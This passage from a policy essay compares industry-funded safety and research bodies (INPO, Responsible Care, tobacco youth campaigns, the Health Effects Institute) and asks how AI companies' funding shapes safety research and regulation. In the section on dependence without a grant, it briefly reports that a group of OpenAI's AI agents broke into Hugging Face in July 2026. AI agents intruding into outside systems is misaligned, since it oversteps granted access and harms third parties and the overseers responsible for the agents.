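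King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies. The gap remained negative (0.070) but was no longer statistically significant. The test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. They therefore claim with some confidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but are much more cautious about whether it slowed improvement.

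Another comparison measured how quickly companies cut their total emissions before and after the programme began. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. Among individual plants followed over time, members' rate rose by about 11 points and non-members' by 19. Members' rate rose less than non-members' in both comparisons, although the plant-level figures suggest that members were making some progress.

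One objection is that comparing members with non-members may understate Responsible Care's benefits, because the programme may have improved non-members' conduct. Its codes asked members to audit their suppliers and customers, and its publicity could have made companies that stayed out look bad. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half across the industry in the ten years, and King and Lenox themselves suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. But Lenox later attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

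Another objection is that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. They might then have had less real pollution left to cut. The study also explains only a small part of the variation between companies, because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment and then stay level for years. These problems weaken the claim that members did worse, but they aren't evidence that members did better, which the association needed to show.

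King and Lenox attribute the result to what the programme was protecting. Fishermen who overfish reduce their own catch, so an agreement to fish less protects something they all need. A chemical company that pollutes a river mainly damages its own reputation, which a trade association can protect either by cleaning up the river or by improving the public's opinion of the industry, and the second may be cheaper. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that each company is tempted to leave the effort to others because the whole industry bears much of the harm when self-regulation fails.

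The programme later became stricter. In its 2002 reply to the research, the industry pointed to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Basta describes compulsory compliance and audits as remarkable for a programme that some people think began as a defensive move. The research may have contributed to the change. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports King's account of a federal report that credited the research with a direct role. King later thought that effective schemes discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use outsiders to check compliance.

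Such checks need information, which in this case came from emissions reports required by law. Without those reports, the only evidence on members' performance would have been their own assessments. King and Lenox observe that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

### Two campaigns against teenage smoking

In 1998, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, launched "Think. Don't Smoke", a television campaign with an annual budget of more than $100 million. The advertisements generally showed confident teenagers explaining why they had decided not to smoke, and left out addiction and the long-term damage to health.

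That November, 46 states settled their lawsuits against the tobacco companies for $206 billion over the first 25 years. Some of the settlement money established a nonprofit that became the American Legacy Foundation. Its directors in 2002 were state politicians and attorneys general, health experts and a student, with no tobacco company representatives. In February 2000 the foundation launched its own campaign, "truth", which showed rebellious teenagers attacking cigarette companies for marketing a product that kills 1,200 people a day. The campaign is the closest thing to a test of how the same industry's money is used under different control.

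The foundation surveyed 3,439 people aged 12 to 17 by telephone before "truth" began, and 6,233 ten months later. *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002), a report for the foundation, counted teenagers as having seen an advertisement only if they could describe what happened in it. Three-quarters of the teenagers could describe a "truth" advertisement, and 66% could describe one from "Think. Don't Smoke".

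The survey also asked whether each advertisement was convincing, whether it caught the teenager's attention, whether it gave good reasons not to smoke, and whether the teenager had talked to friends about it. Each yes counted for one point. The average score was 2.79 out of 4 for "truth" and 2.57 for "Think. Don't Smoke". The difference depended greatly on who was watching:

| Teenagers aged 12 to 17 | "truth" | "Think. Don't Smoke" |
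|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers firmly against smoking | 2.86 | 2.73 |
| Non-smokers open to smoking | 2.80 | 2.50 |
| Current smokers | 2.62 | 2.05 |

The Philip Morris campaign therefore did nearly as well as "truth" with teenagers who were unlikely to smoke anyway, but much worse with the ones who needed persuading. Black teenagers were an exception and rated the two campaigns about equally, perhaps because one memorable Philip Morris advertisement featured a Black teenager.

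*Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002), a journal article based on the same surveys, examined attitudes and intentions. Teenagers who had seen "truth" were more likely to hold anti-tobacco views. According to the Communication Initiative's summary of the article, agreement with several of the campaign's messages shifted by between 6.6% and 26.4% in the intended direction between the two surveys. Exposure to "Think. Don't Smoke" was generally not linked to anti-tobacco attitudes. Teenagers who had seen it were more open to the idea of smoking, and the researchers concluded that it was counterproductive.

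This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because teenagers who are already curious about cigarettes may be more likely to notice and remember advertisements about them. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, reduced this problem by following 16,327 pupils from 2000 to 2002. Among pupils who at first had no intention of smoking soon, those who often saw Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign had 76% higher odds of developing that intention than those who rarely or never saw it. For "truth", the odds were 52% lower. Among pupils who did not smoke at the start, those who often saw "truth" had 25% lower odds of taking it up, while seeing "Think. Don't Smoke" made no measurable difference.

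It still looks doubtful that the Philip Morris campaign caused harm. It was linked with only one of the study's five measures of intention, and it did not lead more pupils to start smoking. Among low-risk pupils, it was linked with stronger anti-smoking views on three questions. Pupils also reported how often they had seen each campaign after the study began, so a growing interest in cigarettes could have affected their answers. The campaign appears not to have reduced smoking, and nobody has firmly established that it increased it.

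The evidence for "truth" also has weaknesses. The 2009 study grew out of an experiment in which researchers matched communities and randomly assigned some to receive extra "truth" advertising, which is a better design than comparing pupils by what they remember. The extra advertising produced only modest differences in how many pupils knew the campaign, and no significant differences in their attitudes or smoking. With only seven communities, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

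The best evidence for an effect on smoking comes from Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a Dose—Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads*. They used an annual national survey of about 50,000 pupils from 1997 to 2002 to compare areas that received more "truth" advertising with areas that received less. Instead of relying on people's memory of the advertisements, they measured exposure in each of the country's 210 television markets by multiplying the share of the target audience reached by how often the advertisements reached them (*truth campaign*). They also controlled for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control and family background.

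Smoking among these pupils fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002, and the 2005 paper attributes about 22% of that fall, or about 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. A later study that followed 8,904 adolescents estimated that "truth" may have kept as many as 450,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2000 and 2004, according to the review *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*. The effect may fade, though. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* compared the advertising pupils could have seen in their last year of school with their smoking one and two years later, and found no lasting effect.

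The foundation's president, Cheryl Healton, was an author of the 2002 and 2005 papers, and a member of its staff was an author of the 2009 paper. Researchers with a stake in "truth" therefore produced much of the evidence that it beat its rival, and readers should treat that evidence as they would industry research. Other sources offer some support for the studies. Donovan's *Tobacco industry smoking prevention advertisements* (2006) reviewed several assessments that used different methods and reported a general conclusion that the Philip Morris advertisements worked less well than those of health organisations. *Big Surprise*, by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, cites another 2006 study that found industry advertisements for young people ineffective, though the group opposes the industry.

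Philip Morris may have designed its campaign to fail. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* (2025), a study of Chinese teenagers' reactions to such advertisements, describes internal industry documents that support this suspicion. Under a plan called Project Sunrise, Philip Morris aimed to repair its image and deflect regulation. Companies counted media coverage of their campaigns but did not evaluate whether fewer teenagers smoked.

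On the other hand, a company could have chosen in good faith to show attractive young people refusing cigarettes. Pechmann and Reibling tested state campaigns on pupils and found such advertisements the most persuasive. Goldman and Glantz, who used 186 focus groups, found that attacks on the industry worked better. But Philip Morris could hardly have chosen that message, because the advertisements would have attacked Philip Morris. Its control of the money therefore ruled out an effective message before anyone had tested it, whatever its intentions.

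The two campaigns differed in more than who controlled them. One was voluntary and the other came from a legal settlement, and the foundation could learn from earlier state campaigns. Independent control also did not make the funding permanent. Davis and colleagues report that funding for "truth" fell by more than half after its peak in 2001. Florida had run its own "truth" campaign since 1998 as part of a state programme with a budget of $78 million. By 2003, according to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, legislators had cut the programme's budget to $1 million, and smoking later rose among teenagers aged 16 and over.

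### Air pollution research

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers each pay about half of the core budget of the Health Effects Institute, which began work in 1980 and is run by an independent board. Vehicle makers would benefit from research that made exhaust look harmless, while the EPA might welcome research that justified its rules. Because both fund the institute, neither can easily dismiss its findings as biased toward the other.

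When the EPA proposed limits on fine particles in the air in the 1990s, it relied partly on the Six Cities study, a Harvard project on air pollution and death rates. Industry groups asked for the underlying data. The Harvard researchers had promised participants confidentiality and did not want to give their records to companies with a stake in the outcome. They agreed instead to let the Health Effects Institute arrange a reanalysis, and the institute chose a team that had not worked on the original study.

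An institute that the carmakers controlled would have had trouble getting those records, and one that the EPA controlled would have had trouble convincing the carmakers. Joint funding and independent control made the check possible. The case is less useful for judging how the arrangement affected the quality of the research, because there was no body with the same funding but different control to compare it with. Tobacco companies also funded research, but on very different terms.

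### What separated the results

The important differences were how much control funders kept over the money and the work, and whether anyone outside could punish poor work.

| Body | Who paid | Who controlled it | Outside pressure | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Reactor operators | Reactor operators | The NRC and insurers | Interviews; no uninspected plants to compare |
| Responsible Care | Chemical companies | Their trade association | Little before 2000 | Members cut emissions no faster than others |
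| "Think. Don't Smoke" | Philip Morris | Philip Morris | No outside check on the campaign | No measurable fall in smoking |
| "truth" | Cigarette makers, under a settlement | State officials and health experts | The settlement itself | About 22% of a large fall in teenage smoking |
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle makers | An independent board | The EPA, as joint funder | No comparable body |

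Industry control alone does not explain the failures, because the reactor operators controlled INPO. An operator that prevented an accident at another plant protected its own business, whereas Philip Morris would have lost future customers if its campaign had worked. Taking control away from a company therefore seems most important when doing the work well would reduce its income or expose its mistakes. An AI developer that pays to fix flaws in hospital software is in roughly the operators' position, while one that pays for public education about the dangers of its own products is closer to Philip Morris's.

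The comparison between INPO and Responsible Care is more informative about sanctions. Both began after a disaster, and both answered to the companies they were meant to improve. Reactor operators faced experienced inspectors, insurers and a regulator that could close a plant, while chemical companies graded themselves and their trade association expelled nobody. But there were also fewer reactor operators, and they competed less with each other, which made it easier for them to share information and notice who was shirking. The leading AI developers are also few, but they compete much harder.

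Public authorities helped in different ways. The NRC could impose a punishment that INPO could not. State attorneys general obtained the money for "truth" and kept the companies that paid for it from running it. The EPA paid part of the Health Effects Institute's budget, so the institute did not depend on carmakers alone. The government required chemical companies to report their emissions but did not enforce Responsible Care, so outsiders could eventually see that the program was not working but could not make it work. A regulator that backs an industry-funded body therefore seems to need both information and some power to act on it.

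With only five bodies that differ in so many ways, no comparison can isolate the effect of one feature. The bodies also have no common measure of success, since one aimed to prevent rare accidents, another to cut pollution and a third to change teenagers' minds. They are not a random sample either. Rees's publisher describes INPO's success as surprising, and researchers studied Responsible Care because it was a leading example of self-regulation. Ordinary industry programmes that did moderately well, or quietly closed, attract fewer books and studies. A sample that included them could show that industry-funded bodies without outside sanctions succeed more often than these cases suggest, or that bodies like INPO fail more often.

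## How industry money affects research questions and findings

Company money can bias research findings in favor of the company's products, and it can change which questions researchers ask. Bias in a finding comes from something in the study, such as its design, analysis or wording, but the questions can change even when every paper is honest. If a soft-drink maker pays for ten sound studies of exercise and obesity, all ten may be right, and doctors will still know little about how sugar affects weight.

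### Kinder findings

Medicine has the best evidence on slanted findings. Most clinical trial reports name their funders, and trials in one area are often similar enough to compare, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and four colleagues, brought together 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

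Lundh and colleagues reported the differences as risk ratios, here the share of sponsored studies with a favourable result divided by the share of other studies with one. For whether a treatment worked, the ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers). So if 50 of every 100 other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. For the studies' overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). For harms it was 1.37, but this came from only four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 means any difference could be in either direction. They rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

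Sponsored studies allocated patients to treatments and followed them up about as well as other studies, and were better at concealing who received which treatment, so careless methods don't explain the gap. But their conclusions matched their results less often (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). A doctor who reads only the conclusions may therefore think a drug is better than the data show.

Part of the explanation is probably what companies test their drugs against. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company, or with a different dose of the same drug. Beating a placebo is much easier than beating a competitor's best product. Such a trial can pass every standard check on its methods, because the checks cover how fairly the researchers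 ran the comparison, not whether patients needed that comparison.

Some researchers think critics should ignore who funded a study. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* argues that, short of fraud, any corrupting influence should show up in a study's protocol, design and analysis, where anyone can look for it. The Cochrane review counts against this, since the usual tools for finding bias missed whatever caused the gap. The argument is partly right, because a weak comparison does appear in the protocol and a reader who thinks to ask about it will notice, but a reader can't tell from a single paper which studies were never run.

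The Cochrane comparison also cannot prove that sponsorship caused the difference, because nobody assigns sponsors to studies at random. Companies may pay for large trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, which would explain some of the gap. That explanation fits food less well, since people already drink milk and cola when the research starts. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had paid for the study. Among the intervention studies, none of the 16 funded only by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding.

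Newer data from medicine show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those funded jointly by industry and others.

Animal studies of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, are an exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled these studies and found larger benefits in those without industry money. Industry-sponsored papers still drew favourable conclusions somewhat more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though that difference could be chance. One plausible reason for the smaller industry estimates is that companies use animal studies to decide whether to pay for expensive human trials, and they gain nothing by misleading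 themselves at that stage. If so, company research should be most reliable when the company needs the answer for its own decisions, and least reliable when it wants to persuade somebody else.

### The choice of questions

In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) looked for every study, in any field, of how sponsors affect the choice of research topics, and found 36. Nineteen of these compared the topics of industry-funded and other research, and found that companies favour topics that could lead to something they can sell. In the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), Fabbri gives the example of food companies, which tend to pay for research on single nutrients rather than whole diets, because a manufacturer can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it.

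Seven of the 36 studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, and showed that companies deliberately promoted research topics that supported their legal and political positions. Another ten asked researchers about their experience. Researchers generally knew that sponsorship could affect priorities, but they disagreed about how much say industry should have, and those who took its money tended to be more comfortable with it.

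The effect can be large in food research. In a separate study by Fabbri's group, 40% of the projects sponsored by the food industry were about lack of physical activity and 10% were about highly processed food. Only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars had published enough detail to analyse, so the figures may not represent the whole industry.

Comparisons like these cannot show whether sponsors changed anyone's mind. A company may have drawn researchers away from sugar, or it may have given more money to people who already studied exercise. The first would reduce the amount of research on sugar, while the second would leave that amount unchanged but make it a smaller share of what journalists and officials read. Studies of universities have reached different conclusions about whether industry ties distort their research at all, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing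 on?* points out. Many of these studies rely on interviews, and researchers may not notice what influences them.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "industrial selection" for the practice of funding researchers whose approach already suits the company and then leaving them alone. Suppose 100 researchers study whether a product causes a harm that develops slowly. Fifty run short experiments, which usually miss the harm, and fifty run long studies, which usually find it. Each publishes one paper a year, so the evidence looks evenly divided. The manufacturer then funds the fifty who run short experiments, and they each start publishing three papers a year. Now about 150 of the 200 papers find no harm, although nobody has changed a method or misreported a result. The funded researchers' longer publication lists also make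 them more likely to become editors and reviewers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say something like this happened in heart research, where drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective.

### Tobacco's research committee

In 1954, as evidence built up that smoking caused lung cancer, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. They planned to fund scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease, so that the question would still seem open. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, sugar producers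 had founded a similar body in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

Some of the research that tobacco companies promoted was sound. They encouraged work on the link between asbestos and lung cancer, which is real. Such work could save lives in factories and shipyards while also directing attention away from cigarettes.

The 1998 settlement that paid for the "truth" campaign also required the companies to dissolve the committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research, along with two other industry bodies. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that a court banned the companies in 2006 from recreating these bodies in any form. Outsiders know how the companies worked because litigation and whistleblowers released millions of pages of internal documents. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the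 16 Cities Study*, which examines a tobacco-funded study of second-hand smoke, argues that published research can reveal a bias, but only the internal documents show how the industry produced it.

Outsiders have no archive of AI developers' documents on the scale of the tobacco industry's, so the developers' intentions are much harder to establish. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect because cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, while several AI developers say theirs could be. A developer that has announced a danger gains little from funding people to doubt it. It could gain more by influencing which dangers get attention, so the choice of research questions is the more serious worry in AI.

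### What AI companies study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on that choice. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They divided credit proportionally for papers whose authors came from several institutions.

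The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and about testing and evaluation. Most of this work concerned models before release. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models estimate what share of the testing research dealt seriously with problems after release, and the estimates ranged from 15% to 35%. Company interest in bias, such as a model treating job applicants differently by race, had declined.

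Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and problems. About 4% of the companies' papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. Dividing their counts by each group's total output (1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers, after adjusting for authorship) shows where the difference lies:

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Share of company output | Share of university output |
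|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 9 | 53 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 24 | 28 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Universities devoted nearly three times as large a share of their attention to misinformation as companies did, while companies devoted twice as large a share to accuracy. We would expect this if companies study the problems that drive customers away. A chatbot that invents facts annoys the person paying for it, while false stories written with its help mostly hurt other people. Universities and companies gave persuasion almost the same share of their attention. None of the papers covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, although families had already sued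 one chatbot company over its effect on teenagers. Universities neglected these subjects too, so company incentives can't fully explain the omission.

The counts are small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. The search for medical papers, for instance, looked for terms such as "hospital" and "clinician". Strauss and colleagues could also count only published work, and a company may study a problem closely without publishing the results.

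The study compares researchers by employer, not by funder, so it cannot show that company money changed what any academic studied. Researchers at companies and universities write about different things, which may be because companies have unreleased models to test and universities have medical schools. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy, common in AI safety, that treats the model itself as a possible cause of catastrophe, but their figures can't separate the two. Someone who shares that philosophy would think the effort belongs in work before release and would not regard the pattern as a gap. The companies also devoted a larger share of their output to safety than the universities did, 16% against 12%.

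Company papers are cited 78 times on average, compared with 22 for university papers, so company choices matter more than the number of company papers suggests. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found a similar pattern for industry funding, using acknowledgements to identify the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and nonprofit funders supported about half of all papers from 2018 to 2022. But 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another and newer work.

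This is evidence of attention, but weak evidence of what causes it. Companies may choose stronger researchers, or give them computing power that makes better papers possible. Papers on the same expensive kind of model would cite one another regardless of who funded them. Gnewuch and Ruas did not examine whether the funded papers avoided awkward subjects, and their data end in 2022, before most of the current spending on AI. Acknowledgements also undercount funding because some authors leave it out.

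### When the same company has the money and the data

In an October 2025 article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology research is more vulnerable to industry influence than other fields because companies control both the data and much of the funding. A scientist who distrusts a drug company can buy the drug and test it, but a researcher who wants to know how millions of people use a chatbot has to ask the company for the records. The article relies on examples, mostly from social media, and does not measure how common the problems are.

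A company that demands stronger evidence of its products' influence than of their benefits will look better than it should. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published internal research on its products' benefits for wellbeing that accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance. A joint study of the 2020 American election was stricter. People who stopped using the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, a difference with a 1.5% probability of arising by chance. After the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested, that probability rose to 7.6%, and they did not count the result as significant. The correction is good practice, and different teams ran the two studies.

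Readers often can't tell who has taken money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people whom Meta said it had given awards or fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. The first number counts people and the second counts publications, and some recipients may have published nothing relevant, so the comparison suggests a problem but doesn't show its size. Such ties are also common in AI research. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

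### Dependence without a grant

An evaluator can depend on an AI company without taking its money. Testing a model thoroughly requires access that only the developer can give, and Strauss and colleagues report that academic partnerships with AI companies typically limit that access heavily and require the company's approval before publication. Social media companies have already withdrawn access that researchers relied on. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to follow posts, and X told some researchers to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

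In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood had received $36 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving the previous November. OpenAI had no control over that money, but it chose Redwood and will choose who investigates its next breach. If Redwood hopes to be asked again, it has a reason to be tactful. It also has a reason to be frank, because a report from a reviewer known for leniency would not be convincing. Outsiders can't tell which reason is usually stronger without knowing which evaluators a company turned away.

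Foundations can depend on AI companies too. Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, says Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, and Tuna told Stanford PACS that more than $200 million of it, roughly a fifth, came from other donors. That share may grow, because Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic's executives, according to Smith. He also quotes an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic wealth. Spending a tenth of that each year would mean giving away nearly $40 billion. Since then Anthropic has listed its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises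 Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' market value. By Ransohoff's figures, if AI shares lost half their value before the donors sold, annual giving would fall from $37 billion to about $18 billion. A serious accident could cause such a fall, so funding might shrink just when the public most needed investigators.

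A conflict of interest could also arise if Anthropic's shareholders came to fund Redwood, because they would be paying for reviews of their main competitor. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that the Anthropic donors are individuals. That answers the charge that one company controls Coefficient, but those individuals still share an interest in Anthropic's share price. They could reduce that interest by selling early and giving cash. So far this is mainly a concern about future money, since Redwood's grant came from a foundation funded mostly by Moskovitz and Tuna.

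### How well the companies' defence holds up

Companies can reply, correctly, that they have data, models and skills that nobody else has. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026), written by university academics, advises universities not to compete with private laboratories at the technical frontier. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also want collaboration to continue, because it gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get.

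But companies have the data to themselves partly because they choose not to share it. Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics limited samples of records of how AI systems behave in use, letting approved auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and allowing regulators to demand the rest. Companies that shared would get some legal protection. The European Union has made a start with social media through its Digital Services Act. The companies' special knowledge is therefore a good reason to work with them, but not to let them approve a study's design or publication.

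Companies can also point out that they report harms from their own products. Anthropic has described criminals using Claude to commit recruitment fraud, write malicious software and run networks of fake accounts. It has also published research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. These disclosures are more candid than anything the tobacco companies volunteered. The reports on criminals are weaker evidence of candour than the sycophancy research, because readers will mostly blame the criminals, while flattery comes from the product itself. Strauss and colleagues complain that company disclosures concentrate on malicious use and pass over harm from ordinary commercial use.

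A company that publishes some evidence of harm may also leave much of it unpublished. Meta's own researchers found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with worries about their bodies saw, against 3.3% for other teenagers. Meta is now running a project on teenagers' wellbeing with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, but the outside laboratories are not allowed to ask what content the users saw. To judge a company's candour, outsiders would need to know how many studies it began and how many it published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals require independent ethical approval, and perhaps registration, for company experiments on people, which would give some idea of the proportion that companies publish.

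Defenders also argue that a company can't bury a bad result if academics have the right to publish whatever they find. The 2020 election project offers a partial test. Its researchers announced their hypotheses and analyses in advance and said that they hid no results. Yet Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study without telling the public. Those measures reduced the harmful content that participants could have seen, and the papers' reviewers did not know about them. The right to publish protected the findings, but it couldn't stop Meta from influencing the research question or the conditions of the study.

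Pooled funding, in which several companies pay into one fund, stops any single company from punishing a critic. AI developers have tried it on a small scale. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million in 2024 to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded. Redwood's single grant from Coefficient was 36 times as large.

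Pooling money helps most when the contributors want different things. A fund shared by OpenAI and Anthropic might well pay for research that embarrassed one of them. It would have less reason to pay for research that embarrassed both, such as work on emotional dependence on chatbots. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee was a joint project of competing companies that shared an interest in doubt about the harms of smoking. Carmakers also pooled money for the Health Effects Institute, but a regulator paid half and an independent board chose the research.

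## Whether voluntary action weakens the demand for regulation

A developer's funding of AI safety work could leave the public worse off by weakening support for regulation, even if the developer pays for the right projects, lets an independent board run the research and publishes every result. Economists worked out how this could happen in earlier studies of polluters.

### Doing just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treated politics as a market that the public can choose to enter. An established firm may build more factories than it needs so that a newcomer expects to lose money and stays out of its market. Similarly, firms make the public better off to keep it from entering politics and demanding a law.

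In the model, polluting firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers look at those cuts and decide whether to organise, which takes time and money. If they organise, they and the firms both lobby, and the government sets a standard that reflects how hard each side lobbied. If they don't, the government passes no law, and the voluntary cuts are their only protection. The model assumes that the government acts only under pressure, that consumers can judge the value of the cuts, and that firms don't reverse the cuts once the threat of a law is gone.

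Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 100 to the public and that winning it would cost 60 in campaigning, leaving the public 40 better off. If firms voluntarily offer protection worth 40, a law would add only 60, which is what the campaign would cost, so the public has no reason to start one. An offer worth 35 would not prevent a campaign, because a law would then add 65 at a cost of 60. The firms therefore offer either 40 or nothing.

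The public loses nothing, since it ends up with 40 either way. If obeying the law would have cost the firms 30 and the voluntary protection costs them 10, they save 20. Maxwell and colleagues reach a similar result in general terms, setting out conditions under which self-regulation, where it happens, makes some people better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included.

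A company can take voluntary action purely to avoid a law without doing harm. People who want more protection may still dislike the outcome, because the public gets 40 units of protection instead of the 100 a law would have provided. But campaigning for that law would have used up volunteers' time, legal fees and other resources worth the other 60 units.

### Offers worth less than they look

All this depends on the public judging the offer correctly. If the firms' protection looks like 40 but delivers 15, the public doesn't campaign and ends up 25 worse off than if it had. Underestimating the offer does the public no harm. If an offer worth 40 looks like 15, the public campaigns for a law that adds 60, but the burden of campaigning is also 60, so it ends up with 40 as before. A company's publicity department therefore has every reason to encourage the harmful mistake, which is overestimating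 the offer.

AI developers' contributions are especially easy to misjudge because almost nobody has tested the measures they fund against harms that involve AI. Companies announce the size of a fund in dollars, which may be a poor guide to how much protection it provides.

An accurately described offer can also leave the public worse off if the firms make campaigning more expensive. Suppose their lobbying raises the cost of winning the law from 60 to 80. The public would then net 20 from the law instead of 40, so an offer worth 20 is enough to prevent a campaign. Each unit added to the cost of campaigning reduces the offer needed by one unit, so a firm that gives to good causes while lobbying against a bill may be doing both as part of one plan.

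The model also treats the public as one person, while in practice a few groups run most campaigns. Suppose these groups would get only 70 of the law's 100 but pay the whole 60 for the campaign. They would net 10, so the firms need to offer them only 10. If the same offer gives everybody else 8, the public gets 18 in total, 22 less than the 40 it would net from the law. A small grant to the groups most likely to campaign could therefore prevent more campaigning than a much larger one spread across the country.

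*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how a firm, activists and a regulator behave over time. The activists can boycott the firm, though this also hurts them. If there is no regulator, the firm cleans up to prevent or end a boycott, which helps the activists and hurts the firm. If there is a regulator, the firm cleans up to keep it from acting. The firm then benefits from being able to regulate itself and the activists lose, so they boycott to bring public regulation closer. Self-regulation saves administrative costs in this model but delays public regulation. By this logic, an AI safety fund does more good in a country that has no means of regulating AI than in one where a bill is about to pass.

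### Do firms respond to the threat?

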